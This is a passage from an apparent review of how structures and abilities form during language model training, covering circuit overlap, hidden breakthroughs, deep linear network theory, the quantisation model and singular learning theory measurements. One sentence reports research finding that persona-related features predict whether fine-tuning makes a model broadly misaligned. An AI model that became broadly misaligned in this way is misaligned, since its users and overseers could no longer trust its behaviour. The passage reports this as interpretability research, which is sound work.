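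The models agreed less about individual answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of runs ended at about 0.5. Agreement had been higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000, probably because the models initially chose the same wrong answers. High agreement between seeds therefore doesn't always mean that the models have learned the same thing. The study did not compare circuits, so although the runs shared a timetable, they may not have used the same heads.

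### From next-token prediction to diffusion

A new training objective disturbs a model more than a new seed does. An ordinary, autoregressive language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied two masked diffusion models that developers had made by further training the autoregressive models Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B.

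For each task, they kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores in each model. They measured overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, and calculated the average layer of the important components.

| Task | Original model | Edge overlap | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Qwen | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
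| Indirect objects | LLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-Than | Qwen | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-Than | LLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Filling a gap in a text | Qwen | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Filling a gap in a text | LLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that reaches a target, so an early choice depends on how the expression will end. The Qwen pair's circuits shared only about 16 of their 1,000 edges on this task, compared with about 324 on indirect objects. Removing the shared edges reduced accuracy on indirect objects to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other edges left it at 92.4%.

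Kong and colleagues conclude that further training keeps old circuits for tasks that can be solved by reading from left to right and reorganises them for tasks that cannot. The shift to earlier layers supports this well. The overlap figures support it less clearly, because the Qwen pair shared more edges when filling gaps than when identifying indirect objects. For Countdown, the comparison also covers only the roughly 20% of problems that both models solved. The further training changed both the data and the objective, so the study cannot show which of them moved the computation.

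### Finding transitions when the total loss is smooth

So far, researchers have mostly known which structure or ability to look for. They could not have identified it from the total loss, which averages over too many tokens for a single ability to stand out. If a new ability reduces the loss by 2 on one token in a thousand, the average falls by 0.002. When many such improvements happen at different times, the loss curve looks smooth.

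One remedy is to measure a single ability at every checkpoint, as Olsson's team did when they compared the loss early and late in a text. Another is to follow the loss on individual tokens, which Barez and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues did in 2024 for a million tokens of unseen text across five training runs. Models learned frequent tokens earlier and more consistently, and short repetitive phrases before longer coherent text. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly at the same points in different runs, so random fluctuation is an unlikely explanation.

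A token may depend on several abilities learned at different times, though, and its own loss adds their effects together. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate them with a method called POLCA. It works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, find the directions in parameter space along which the loss is most sharply curved.
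2. For each token and direction, estimate how much the network's movement in that direction changed the token's loss.
3. Add these changes up over training, which gives one curve for each token and direction.
4. For each direction separately, group tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

For a direction b, the estimate in the second step is

change in loss ≈ (b · gradient of the token's loss) × (b · movement of the parameters) + a correction for curvature

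If the parameters move by 0.1 along b and the gradient of a token's loss in that direction is −3, the first term is −0.3. The term is zero for a token whose loss has no slope along b.

The researchers tested POLCA on a small transformer that added three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position, but did not isolate the sums that required carrying a 1. In the best group, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best group from POLCA. This comparison slightly favors POLCA, because it produces groups for many directions and the 97% comes from the best one. However, one of the two leading directions alone gave a group in which 90% of the tokens involved a carry.

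About 35% of the POLCA groups changed suddenly after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had already levelled off. Kangaslahti and colleagues call these changes hidden breakthroughs. I would be more careful with the word "breakthrough", because a sudden gain along one direction can be offset by a decline along another, leaving the model's predictions much the same. To show that an ability had appeared, one would have to find a matching change in behaviour or in a circuit.

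They also applied the method to a three-layer model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, though the researchers refined the labels by hand. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The method requires frequent checkpoints and a lot of compute to calculate curvature, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a large model.

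### Whether sudden abilities are artefacts of the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden abilities come from all-or-nothing scoring, and their argument applies to training as well as to model size. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers, and its probability for the right one rises steadily from 0.45 to 0.55 during training. Its accuracy on that question jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability passes 0.5. If this happens on many questions at the same time, accuracy on the whole benchmark jumps.

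Plotting the probability or the loss instead removes some of the reported jumps, but not all of them. In grokking, for example, the test loss drops suddenly even though it is a continuous measure. Barez and colleagues also cite sharp changes in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations.

Kendiukhov describes another reply, which is to compare models by how well they predict their training data (their training loss) rather than by their number of parameters. On some difficult tasks, performance stays at chance until the training loss falls below a certain level, then improves. This would explain why an ability seems to depend on size, because larger models usually reach a lower loss. It does not show what changes inside the model at that level.

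I think the critics are right about many benchmark curves, but I don't think all transitions are illusions. The replies do not show that every sharp curve comes from a sudden change inside the network. The circuit behind grokking, for instance, grew gradually. A jump in a continuous measure rules out one artefact, but finding out whether a mechanism formed at that moment still requires looking inside the network.

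### Forecasts and explanations after the event

If mechanisms form before the behaviour that depends on them, they could serve as an early warning. Nearly all the evidence for this is retrospective, as Barez and colleagues point out. Researchers take a measure from the finished mechanism and apply it to old checkpoints, as Nanda's team did with the addition circuit. Such a result shows that a signal was there, but leaves open whether anyone would have picked it out from everything else that was changing, and how often similar signals appear without a new behaviour following.

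In PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the parameters to sort checkpoints into five states. The two failed runs left the usual sequence of states well before their accuracy fell. States defined on models with 31 to 160 million parameters explained 96–97% of the variation in final performance among the ten runs with 410 million. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the regression used counts of five states to fit ten runs, two of which were far worse than the rest. The regression also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to make a reliable prediction, by which time most of the computing is done.

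In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) name total loss as the main success in predicting the results of training. Developers can estimate it before training from the model's size and the computing budget, and they use the estimate to plan runs and notice problems early. Recent work has extended these predictions to some benchmarks.

Individual abilities are harder to predict. In 2024 Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a target task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. They could use the way this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Another method uses a small sample of queries to estimate the risk of rare harmful answers across up to a thousand times as many queries. Both methods rely on the models' behaviour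 and don't require knowing the mechanism behind it.

Memorisation has the most clearly defined forecasting problem, which is to predict, before a large model has finished training, which passages it will be able to recite. If a passage is missed, the finished model could leak private text, whereas a false alarm does much less harm. Partly trained checkpoints of the same model gave better predictions than fully trained smaller models, so the course of training does contain information useful for prediction. But Biderman and colleagues say that the original method was not good enough and that the problem remains open.

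Internal signals have had some success in predicting the results of fine-tuning, a much shorter stage of training. Barez and colleagues report that features associated with a model's persona predict whether fine-tuning will make it broadly misaligned, and that signals available before fine-tuning starts also help to predict the result. For pretraining, the 50 PolyPythias runs would allow a fairer test than most. Researchers could choose a measure and a threshold using one seed, then predict when an ability will appear in the other nine. Their predictions would have to beat a forecast that just repeats the step from the first run, which might do almost as well because early transitions come at nearly the same step in every seed.

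## Theories of why structures appear in stages

Structures can appear in stages during training, even though gradient descent changes every parameter a little at each step and has no stages built into its update rule. A small transformer can stay at 50% accuracy for a long time before its induction heads form, and Pythia models match word frequencies before most of their features appear. Theorists have tried to derive this kind of behaviour from the training equations, mostly in networks simple enough to solve by hand.

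### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has no nonlinear functions, so it just multiplies its input by one matrix after another. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the extra layers change how the network learns because the output depends on products of parameters. Saxe and colleagues solved the training equations for such networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

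One theory splits the task into modes. A mode links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs, and its strength, s, measures how strongly the two are correlated in the training data. In data about living things, the difference between plants and animals would be a strong mode because many other properties depend on it, while the difference between a robin and a canary would be a weak one.

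In a two-layer network, the layers contribute factors a and b to each mode, and the network has learned the mode when ab = s. With a loss of ½(s − ab)², gradient descent changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab grows as

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is small, and it stops when u reaches s. Starting from u₀, the mode is half learned at time

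t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s

which is roughly inversely proportional to the mode's strength. For example, take two modes with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at one millionth:

| Time | Strong mode | Weak mode | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.49 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 0.00 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
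| 9 | 4.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The loss stays flat, drops, stays flat near 0.5 and drops again. The weak and strong modes grow independently, since neither appears in the other's equation. The weak mode grows more than fiftyfold between times 3 and 5, but it starts so small that the loss hardly changes. With a single layer, the equation would be du/dt = s − u and the loss would fall from the first step, so the plateaus come from multiplying layers together.

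The starting value affects the timing much less than the data do. Doubling it would make the weak mode reach its halfway point only about 5% sooner. This fits the finding that Pythia models trained from different seeds follow nearly the same timetable, though a language model is very different from a linear network.

The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights aligned with the modes. Saxe and colleagues also simulated a nonlinear tanh network and saw a similar staggered pattern.

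Small starting weights also matter. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment in which a network of 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and its neurons clustered around the three target directions. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved. Theorists call these the rich and lazy regimes. This theory gives no reason to expect structures to appear in stages in the lazy regime, because the network fits the data without forming new features. The paper cites evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to lazy.

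### From one saddle point to the next

Both plateaus in the example lie near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. The network has learned neither mode at the first saddle point and only the strong mode at the second. Theorists call this kind of training saddle-to-saddle learning.

The most complete result concerns diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own weight, made by multiplying two parameters. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) worked out every saddle that training visits and when it jumps from one to the next, in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero. Much less is known about nonlinear networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* analyses only the escape from the first saddle, where all weights are zero. Along the best escape route, the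 strongest direction in the weight matrix of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, or at least twice as strong in layer 16. The paper suggests that further saddles follow, but doesn't prove it.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a more general account that covers fully connected, convolutional and attention networks. Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and the network behaves as if it had one neuron fewer. The best solution for that narrower network is typically a saddle for the wider one. A tiny difference between the two neurons can then grow until they compute different functions and the loss drops. On this account, training moves from solutions that need few hidden units to ones that need more, where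 a unit may be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

The optimiser also affects how clearly the stages separate. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares gradient descent with SAM, a method that favours parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. SAM learned the directions in the data more evenly than gradient descent did. Language model developers usually use other optimisers, such as Adam, which have a less developed theory.

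Saddle-to-saddle learning explains the plateau before induction heads form well, because the clamping experiments suggested that this circuit depends on a product of several parts. It does not by itself explain grokking, where the plateau is in the test loss, not the training loss.

### Simple statistics first

Another way to order what a network learns is by the statistics of its data. At the start of training, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 0.00002. The average update to a token's overall logit is proportional to

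frequency of the token − probability the model gives it

If "the" makes up 5% of the text, almost every batch raises its logit, whatever words come before it. The model can learn that "Obama" follows "Barack" only from the much rarer positions where "Barack" occurs. Longer patterns are usually rarer still, and many need several components to work together, which also slows learning because the product of their weights grows slowly.

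*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested this order with artificial data that matched only the simple statistics of the training set. Networks did well on these data early in training and then got worse. The decline suggests that the early networks relied on those statistics. The researchers also edited images of one class so that their simple statistics matched those of another, and networks early in training classified them as the other class. For text, *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) used copies of a dataset that preserved only relations among a limited number of tokens. The models' error on the simpler relations levelled off while they were still learning the more complex ones.

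The theory that networks learn simpler statistics first explains why Pythia models fit word frequencies so early, but it can't explain transitions on tasks that have no simpler statistic to learn. In a sparse parity task, the network sees n bits and must say whether an odd number of k particular bits are 1. If k is 3, knowing two of those bits doesn't help you predict the answer. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), earlier researchers found that networks learn such tasks in a sharp transition, after a number of steps that grows as a power of n. Before the transition, a small difference between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant bits keeps growing, but this isn't visible in the loss.

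Researchers also disagree about what "simple" means. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes a related effect called spectral bias, in which networks fit the slowly varying, or low-frequency, parts of a function first. In modular addition, however, the main network that Nanda's team studied used none of the lowest frequencies. Its inputs were arbitrary symbols, and renumbering them can turn any frequency into any other, so a low frequency is no simpler than a high one. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) adds that the simplicity bias depends on design choices, particularly the activation function. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether deep networks minimise any precise measure of complexity.

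### Many abrupt skills and one smooth curve

If a language model learns in stages, it may seem odd that its total loss falls so smoothly. In 2023 Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation called the quantisation model. It divides what a network can learn into separate skills, or quanta, each of which is either absent or complete. The network learns the most frequently useful skills first, and their frequencies fall as a power law:

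pₖ ∝ 1/k^(1+α)

Suppose that a missing skill costs one unit of loss whenever a token requires it. After the network has learned n skills, the avoidable loss is the sum of the remaining frequencies:

L(n) = pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + … ≈ constant/n^α

With α = 1, and with the frequencies scaled to add up to 1, the sum gives:

| Skills learned | Avoidable loss | Drop from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
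| 1 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.000060 |

The first skills produce visible steps in the loss curve, but the 101st removes only about 1% of the remaining avoidable loss. From then on the curve looks smooth, and learning ten times as many skills reduces the avoidable loss about tenfold.

If the network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn any skill, the 100th skill takes 100 times as long to learn as the 10th because it is a hundredth as common. The avoidable loss then falls tenfold for every hundredfold increase in training text. Deep linear networks have a similar relation between mode strength and learning time, so a network whose mode strengths followed a power law could also have a smooth loss curve made up of many separate S-shaped steps.

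Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on a collection of parity tasks with power-law frequencies. For language models, they used gradients to group tokens that seemed to need the same skill, and tentatively found that the frequencies of these groups fit the measured scaling curve. A smooth loss curve alone is weak evidence for the theory, because many skills learned gradually would also produce a smooth curve. Kangaslahti's team found more specific support in the sudden changes in about a third of their token groups.

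The model assumes that skills form abruptly and does not explain why. It also treats skills as independent, although an induction head cannot work without a previous-token head, no matter how often copying would be useful. Finally, α comes from the assumed frequencies. Simon and colleagues say that no existing theory can reliably predict such exponents for realistic systems.

### What learning mechanics would offer interpretability

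Simon and colleagues, who include Michaud, believe results like these are the start of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would use the training equations to predict coarse quantities, as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to explain what a feature means.

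They want the theory to clarify when four common assumptions of interpretability hold, when they fail, and whether they follow from training dynamics and the statistics of the data:

- *Linear representability.* Features correspond to meaningful directions in activation space.
- *Locality.* Features and circuits sit in particular parts of the model.
- *Sparsity.* Each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs.
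- *Compositionality.* Complex computations are built from simpler modules.

Sparse autoencoders depend on features being linearly represented and sparse, and researchers mostly choose the sparsity penalty by trial and error. Deriving these properties might show which layers or kinds of data suit the method. Locality already looks doubtful for behaviours where backup heads take over from ablated ones.

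Simon and colleagues ask interpretability researchers for well-described phenomena that theorists can explain. Much of classical theory used very simple models of data, while circuits such as induction heads show a clear link between structure in the data and the mechanism a network learns. Simon and colleagues also encourage interpretability researchers to use more of the existing mathematics when they study how mechanisms form.

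Modular addition is the best example of this exchange so far. Nanda's team found the waves by reverse-engineering a network, and theorists later derived them from the training data. No comparable derivation exists for a language model, and Simon and colleagues expect that reaching one will take considerable time. Their paper sets out a research programme but does not derive any of the four assumptions. It also leaves open the formal definition of a feature, which such a derivation would need.

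### Circuits as units of selection

*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) describes two accounts of how circuits form, "prune" and "precipitate". On the "prune" account, a random network already contains many rough fragments of circuits, and gradient descent removes the ones that do not help. On the "precipitate" account, the parts of a circuit come together as a whole, much as a crystal forms in a solution.

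The evidence so far does not clearly favour either pruning or precipitation. In networks trained on modular addition, each neuron starts with every frequency and ends with one, which resembles pruning. The parts of an induction circuit speed up one another's growth, which is closer to precipitation, though in two Pythia models previous-token behaviour rose before induction did.

CarolusRenniusVitellius used to think of circuits as units of selection, which training preserves or eliminates much as evolution does organisms. *Fruit of Preterition*, an earlier post on the same blog, explains that to become such a unit, a group of organisms must keep out cheats, police any that arise within it, and suppress competition among its members so that they all reproduce together. Gradient descent updates a single network, which does not reproduce, so the analogy needs another test of which parameters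 belong together.

The test matters because circuits can share parameters, and the prediction of Varma's theory can then depend on which circuit we assign them to. In this theory, training should favour the circuit that needs the smaller squared norm to produce the same logits. Suppose a memorising circuit has a squared norm of 200 and a generalising circuit has 150, with 60 of each in the same parameters. If we count the shared parameters only in the memorising circuit, its squared norm is 200 and the generalising circuit's is 90. If we count them only in the generalising circuit, the memorising circuit's squared norm is 140 and the generalising circuit's is 150, so the theory appears to predict memorisation in the same network.

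CarolusRenniusVitellius once regarded such boundaries as a detail to fill in later, but now considers them the main problem. The essay proposes working backwards by looking for parts that training selects together. These are easy to find in a deep linear network, because the growth rate of a depends on b and the growth rate of b depends on a. But in a language model, an induction head may help both to repeat a phrase and to identify an indirect object, so it could belong to several groups.

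### Changes that none of these accounts predicts

The theories of saddles, simple statistics and quanta all explain new structure by how much it lowers the loss. They do not explain a swap that barely lowers the loss, such as the late change of successor heads in Pythia-160M. *Fruit of Preterition* points out that most changes in a large parameter space have almost no effect on performance. That would allow one head to replace another, but it does not predict when this will happen or which head will take over.

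The theories also don't easily explain why some structures weaken. In the deep linear equation, u never falls while it is below s, so a mode cannot weaken once the network has learned it. But small transformers eventually lost their in-context learning, and many of Pythia's early features weakened for a while around step 128. Nobody has derived the weakening around step 128 from any of these theories.

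## Measuring structure through the geometry of the loss

The learning theorist Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Neural networks are an extreme case. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, so the equivalent settings form a continuous curve. Classical statistics mostly assumes that each setting gives different predictions. Models that meet this assumption (and a related technical condition) are called regular, and the rest are called singular.

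Interpretability researchers hope that how freely a network's parameters can vary without raising the loss depends on the algorithm it has learned. If so, they could detect a new structure by measuring this freedom at each checkpoint, without first reverse-engineering the finished network, which Nanda's team did for modular addition.

### Counting constrained directions

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the data pin down the parameters near a solution. Let K be the rise in loss when the parameters move away from the solution, and consider all nearby settings where K is less than a small number ε. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of these settings:

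volume ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, and m is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases, so the logarithm drops out.

Suppose there are two parameters, u and v, both zero at the solution. If K(u,v) = u² + v², the settings with K below ε fill a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. If K(u,v) = (u + v)², the data constrain only the sum of the parameters, so raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves K unchanged. The low-loss settings form a strip along the line u + v = 0. Within a fixed neighbourhood, the strip's length stays the same as ε shrinks and its width shrinks in proportion to √ε, so λ is 1/2.

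In simple cases like these, a direction along which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, one along which it rises as a fourth power adds 1/4, and a flat direction adds nothing. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, and a singular one can have a much smaller λ. One can also read λ as the number of bits needed to halve the remaining excess loss. Halving ε halves the circle's area, which takes one bit, but leaves 71% of the strip's area, which takes half a bit.

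The coefficient does not depend on how steeply the loss rises. K = 100u² and K = 0.01u² both have a coefficient of 1/2, even though the same change in u from zero raises K 10,000 times as much in the first case.

### Two solutions with the same loss

The theory's main results concern Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and revises it as examples arrive. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. The region around a solution has a free energy, and the region with the lowest free energy receives most of the probability. After n examples, it is approximately

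free energy ≈ n × loss + λ log n

where the loss is the average per example at the solution. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ wins. With coefficients of 20 and 25 and 10,000 examples, the difference is 5 × 9.21 = 46, which makes the simpler solution about 10²⁰ times as probable. Varma's theory of grokking also favours the simpler of two equally accurate solutions, but it measures simplicity by the size of the weights.

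A more complex solution can still win if it is more accurate. Suppose the simple solution has a loss of 0.500 and a coefficient of 20, and the complex one has a loss of 0.499 and a coefficient of 25:

| Examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,184 | 5,220 |
| 100,000 | 50,230 | 50,188 |

The preference switches at about 54,500 examples, where nearly all the probability moves from one region to the other. This gives another account of learning in stages.

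However, developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a single parameter setting and assigns no probabilities. Applying the formula to real training assumes that gradient descent ends up in the regions that the Bayesian posterior favours. Wang and Murfet say that some theory and experiments support this assumption, but they call it a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

### The estimator and its settings

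Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues proposed an estimator in 2023 that most later studies use:

1. Start from the parameters w\* of a checkpoint.
2. Take many small random steps, with a slight push towards lower loss and a slight pull back towards w\*.
3. Average the loss over the settings visited, and subtract the loss at w\*.
4. Multiply the result by a constant, nβ:

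estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at w\*)

If the steps are small and numerous enough, they visit a setting w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ × loss(w) − (γ/2) × ‖w − w\*‖²)

A larger nβ keeps the walk at low loss, and a larger γ keeps it close to w\*. If the parameters have a lot of freedom, the walk easily finds other low-loss settings, so the estimate is low.

The choice of nβ and γ affects what the estimate measures. If the loss rises along one direction as ½μu², that direction contributes

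½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

When γ = 100 and nβ = 10, two directions with μ = 1 and μ = 4 contribute 0.05 and 0.14 to the estimate, so it largely reflects steepness. When nβ rises to 10,000, they contribute 0.495 and 0.499, so the estimate counts constrained directions, as it should under the theory.

The theory also defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, but researchers apply the estimator throughout training, when the network is usually not at a minimum. The walk may then reach settings with a lower loss than w\*, which makes the estimate negative, although λ itself cannot be negative.

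### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two small models. One was a language model with two attention layers, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve of estimates and looked for plateaus, which they used to divide training into stages. Then they looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internals during each stage:

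| Training steps | What the language model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Frequencies of token pairs |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Some preparation for the induction circuit happened earlier than the table suggests. During the second stage, the heads that later formed the circuit began to read from and write to a shared part of the residual stream, although there was not yet any measurable sign of the circuit in the outputs or attention patterns.

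The other model was given pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input. It first learned the best prediction that ignores the examples, then learned to use them. Later it became worse at predicting outputs for unusually large inputs, even as it improved on typical ones. The estimated coefficient fell in these later stages. The researchers suspect this is partly because many weights in the final layer normalisation went to zero, which left the output insensitive to many other parameters.

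The coefficient also fell while the language model was forming previous-token heads, and nobody has explained why. In the usual examples of Bayesian transitions, the coefficient rises, and deep linear networks learn increasingly complex solutions. A fall in the coefficient at constant loss would also lower the free energy, so it is consistent with the formula, but the formula does not predict when it will happen.

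Other seeds produced similar stages. Unlike the progress measures for grokking, a plateau can signal a change before anyone knows what is changing. The evidence for a link is modest, because the researchers searched for changes after they had drawn the stage boundaries, and a network in training is always changing in some way. They also expect the method to catch only large changes. The word "Drives" in the title implies a causal claim that the experiments did not establish. The researchers left the question of cause to future work, and the version published in 2025 omits the word from its title.

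### Measuring one attention head at a time

A coefficient for the whole network does not show where in the network a change happened. To locate changes, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimates the coefficient for a single attention head while holding all other parameters fixed. The method can also replace the training text with other data, such as computer code, to measure how tightly that data constrains the head.

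They used the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged, and an automatic clustering of the curves matched the heads' types. Heads that follow a simple procedure, such as induction, ended with low coefficients, while those that had memorised many multigrams (common token sequences that may have gaps) ended with high ones. The course of training added information, because the researchers could not have sorted the heads confidently from the final values alone.

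Measuring the coefficient on different data distinguished heads that otherwise looked alike. The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. This suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. When the researchers ablated each head, the one with the higher coefficient mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

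The method also led them to a circuit that nobody had described. They estimated each head's coefficient on text from a one-layer model, which can predict only simple multigrams. During the third stage, the coefficients on this text began to fall relative to those on ordinary text. Some of the largest falls were in first-layer heads that ablation had linked to multigrams throughout training. The researchers guessed that these heads were shifting from predicting simple multigrams to passing information to second-layer heads.

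They tested this on brackets. One second-layer head helps to close brackets, and path patching showed that it came to depend on the first-layer heads for nested brackets at about the predicted time. By the end of training, it hardly depended on those heads for brackets without nesting. The researchers used the geometry to decide where to look, and their evidence for the circuit came from the interventions.

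Wang and colleagues caution that nobody knows the true coefficients of a transformer, so they trust the ordering of the estimates more than their values. They combine these coefficients with the study of training over time and call this approach developmental interpretability. Kendiukhov uses the term more broadly, for any study of how mechanisms form, including probes and circuit searches at successive checkpoints. Barez and colleagues list developmental interpretability as one of six orientations in the field.

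### Susceptibilities

A head's coefficient on code averages over a great deal of code. A susceptibility instead describes how a component responds to a small shift in the data, which can be as small as giving one token in one context slightly more weight. Physicists use the word for quantities such as how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field. For component C and a particular token in its context, the definition is

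susceptibility = −covariance(rise in average loss, token's loss − average loss)

where the covariance runs over nearby parameter settings that differ only in C. Suppose that three such settings raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and that the token's loss exceeds the average by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The covariance is 0.0133, so the susceptibility is about −0.013. A negative value means that changes to C that damage the model in general damage this prediction even more, which suggests that C helps with it.

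Each token then has a list of susceptibilities, one for each component. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the method for small language models. According to Wang and Murfet, the second-largest pattern in the table of these susceptibilities linked repeated sequences in the text to the heads of the induction circuit. They have also used susceptibilities to choose training data that promote or delay a structure.

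*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computed 780,000 of these lists for Pythia-14M and plotted them so that tokens with similar lists lie close together. The clusters included words that start sentences, mathematical notation and code-like syntax. These clusters are easy to recognise, but a person could sort many of the tokens the same way from the text alone. A cluster therefore suggests that the model's components treat its tokens alike, but does not show what the components compute.

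### A known circuit in Pythia-1B

These methods had seemed promising in small models, but nobody had compared the loss geometry of a pretrained language model with a circuit found independently. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) made this comparison for Pythia-1B, using the task of predicting the next closing bracket in strings with four types of nested bracket. The fully trained model predicted the correct bracket 59.5% of the time. In most of its errors it predicted an opening bracket, which was usually also legal at that point.

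They first found the circuit without using any geometry. By ablating components, restoring them in turn, and using probes and path patching, they assigned 26 components to five stages:

1. The MLP and the eight heads of the first layer encode the current bracket.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next layers update a record of which brackets are open.
3. Five later heads read which type of bracket must close next.
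4. One MLP converts this type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs shape the final prediction.

On new strings, removing the directions that hold the record of open brackets from the second stage reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 58.4–62.6%. Like other circuits found by ablation, this one may not be the only possible description, but it is a well-tested reference.

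Next they measured the geometry around all 144 components (128 heads and 16 MLPs) at all 154 checkpoints. They moved one component's parameters at a time in random directions and checked that the model's predictions stayed almost the same. The standard estimator had failed this check. In a trial with typical settings, its random walks moved the weights by about three to seven times their usual size. None of the 48 walks ended at weights that preserved the model's predictions, and most estimates were negative. A pull strong enough to keep the walks near their starting point also stopped the loss from affecting where they went.

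Within the safe region, the loss rose almost exactly quadratically, so the Fisher information described it well. This matrix measures how sharply the predictions change as the parameters move in each direction. Ji and colleagues derived two main measures from it. The Fisher trace is the sum of the steepness in all directions. The count is roughly the number of directions steeper than a threshold, and it is closer to what the learning coefficient is meant to capture. They also measured what they call the gain Fisher, which is how sharply the predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down.

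They compared changes in each measure between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of ablating the same component. The table gives the median partial rank correlation, which controls for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of changes have the same ranking and 0 if there is no relation between them.

| Measure | With the component's own ablation effect | With the median ablation effect of all components |
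|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Most of the 0.51 correlation for the Fisher trace came from a trend that the components shared. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components, but a component's trace followed the median of the whole model nearly as well as it followed the component's own effect. Some of the agreement was specific to individual components, because a component's trace usually matched its own effect better than the effects of other components.

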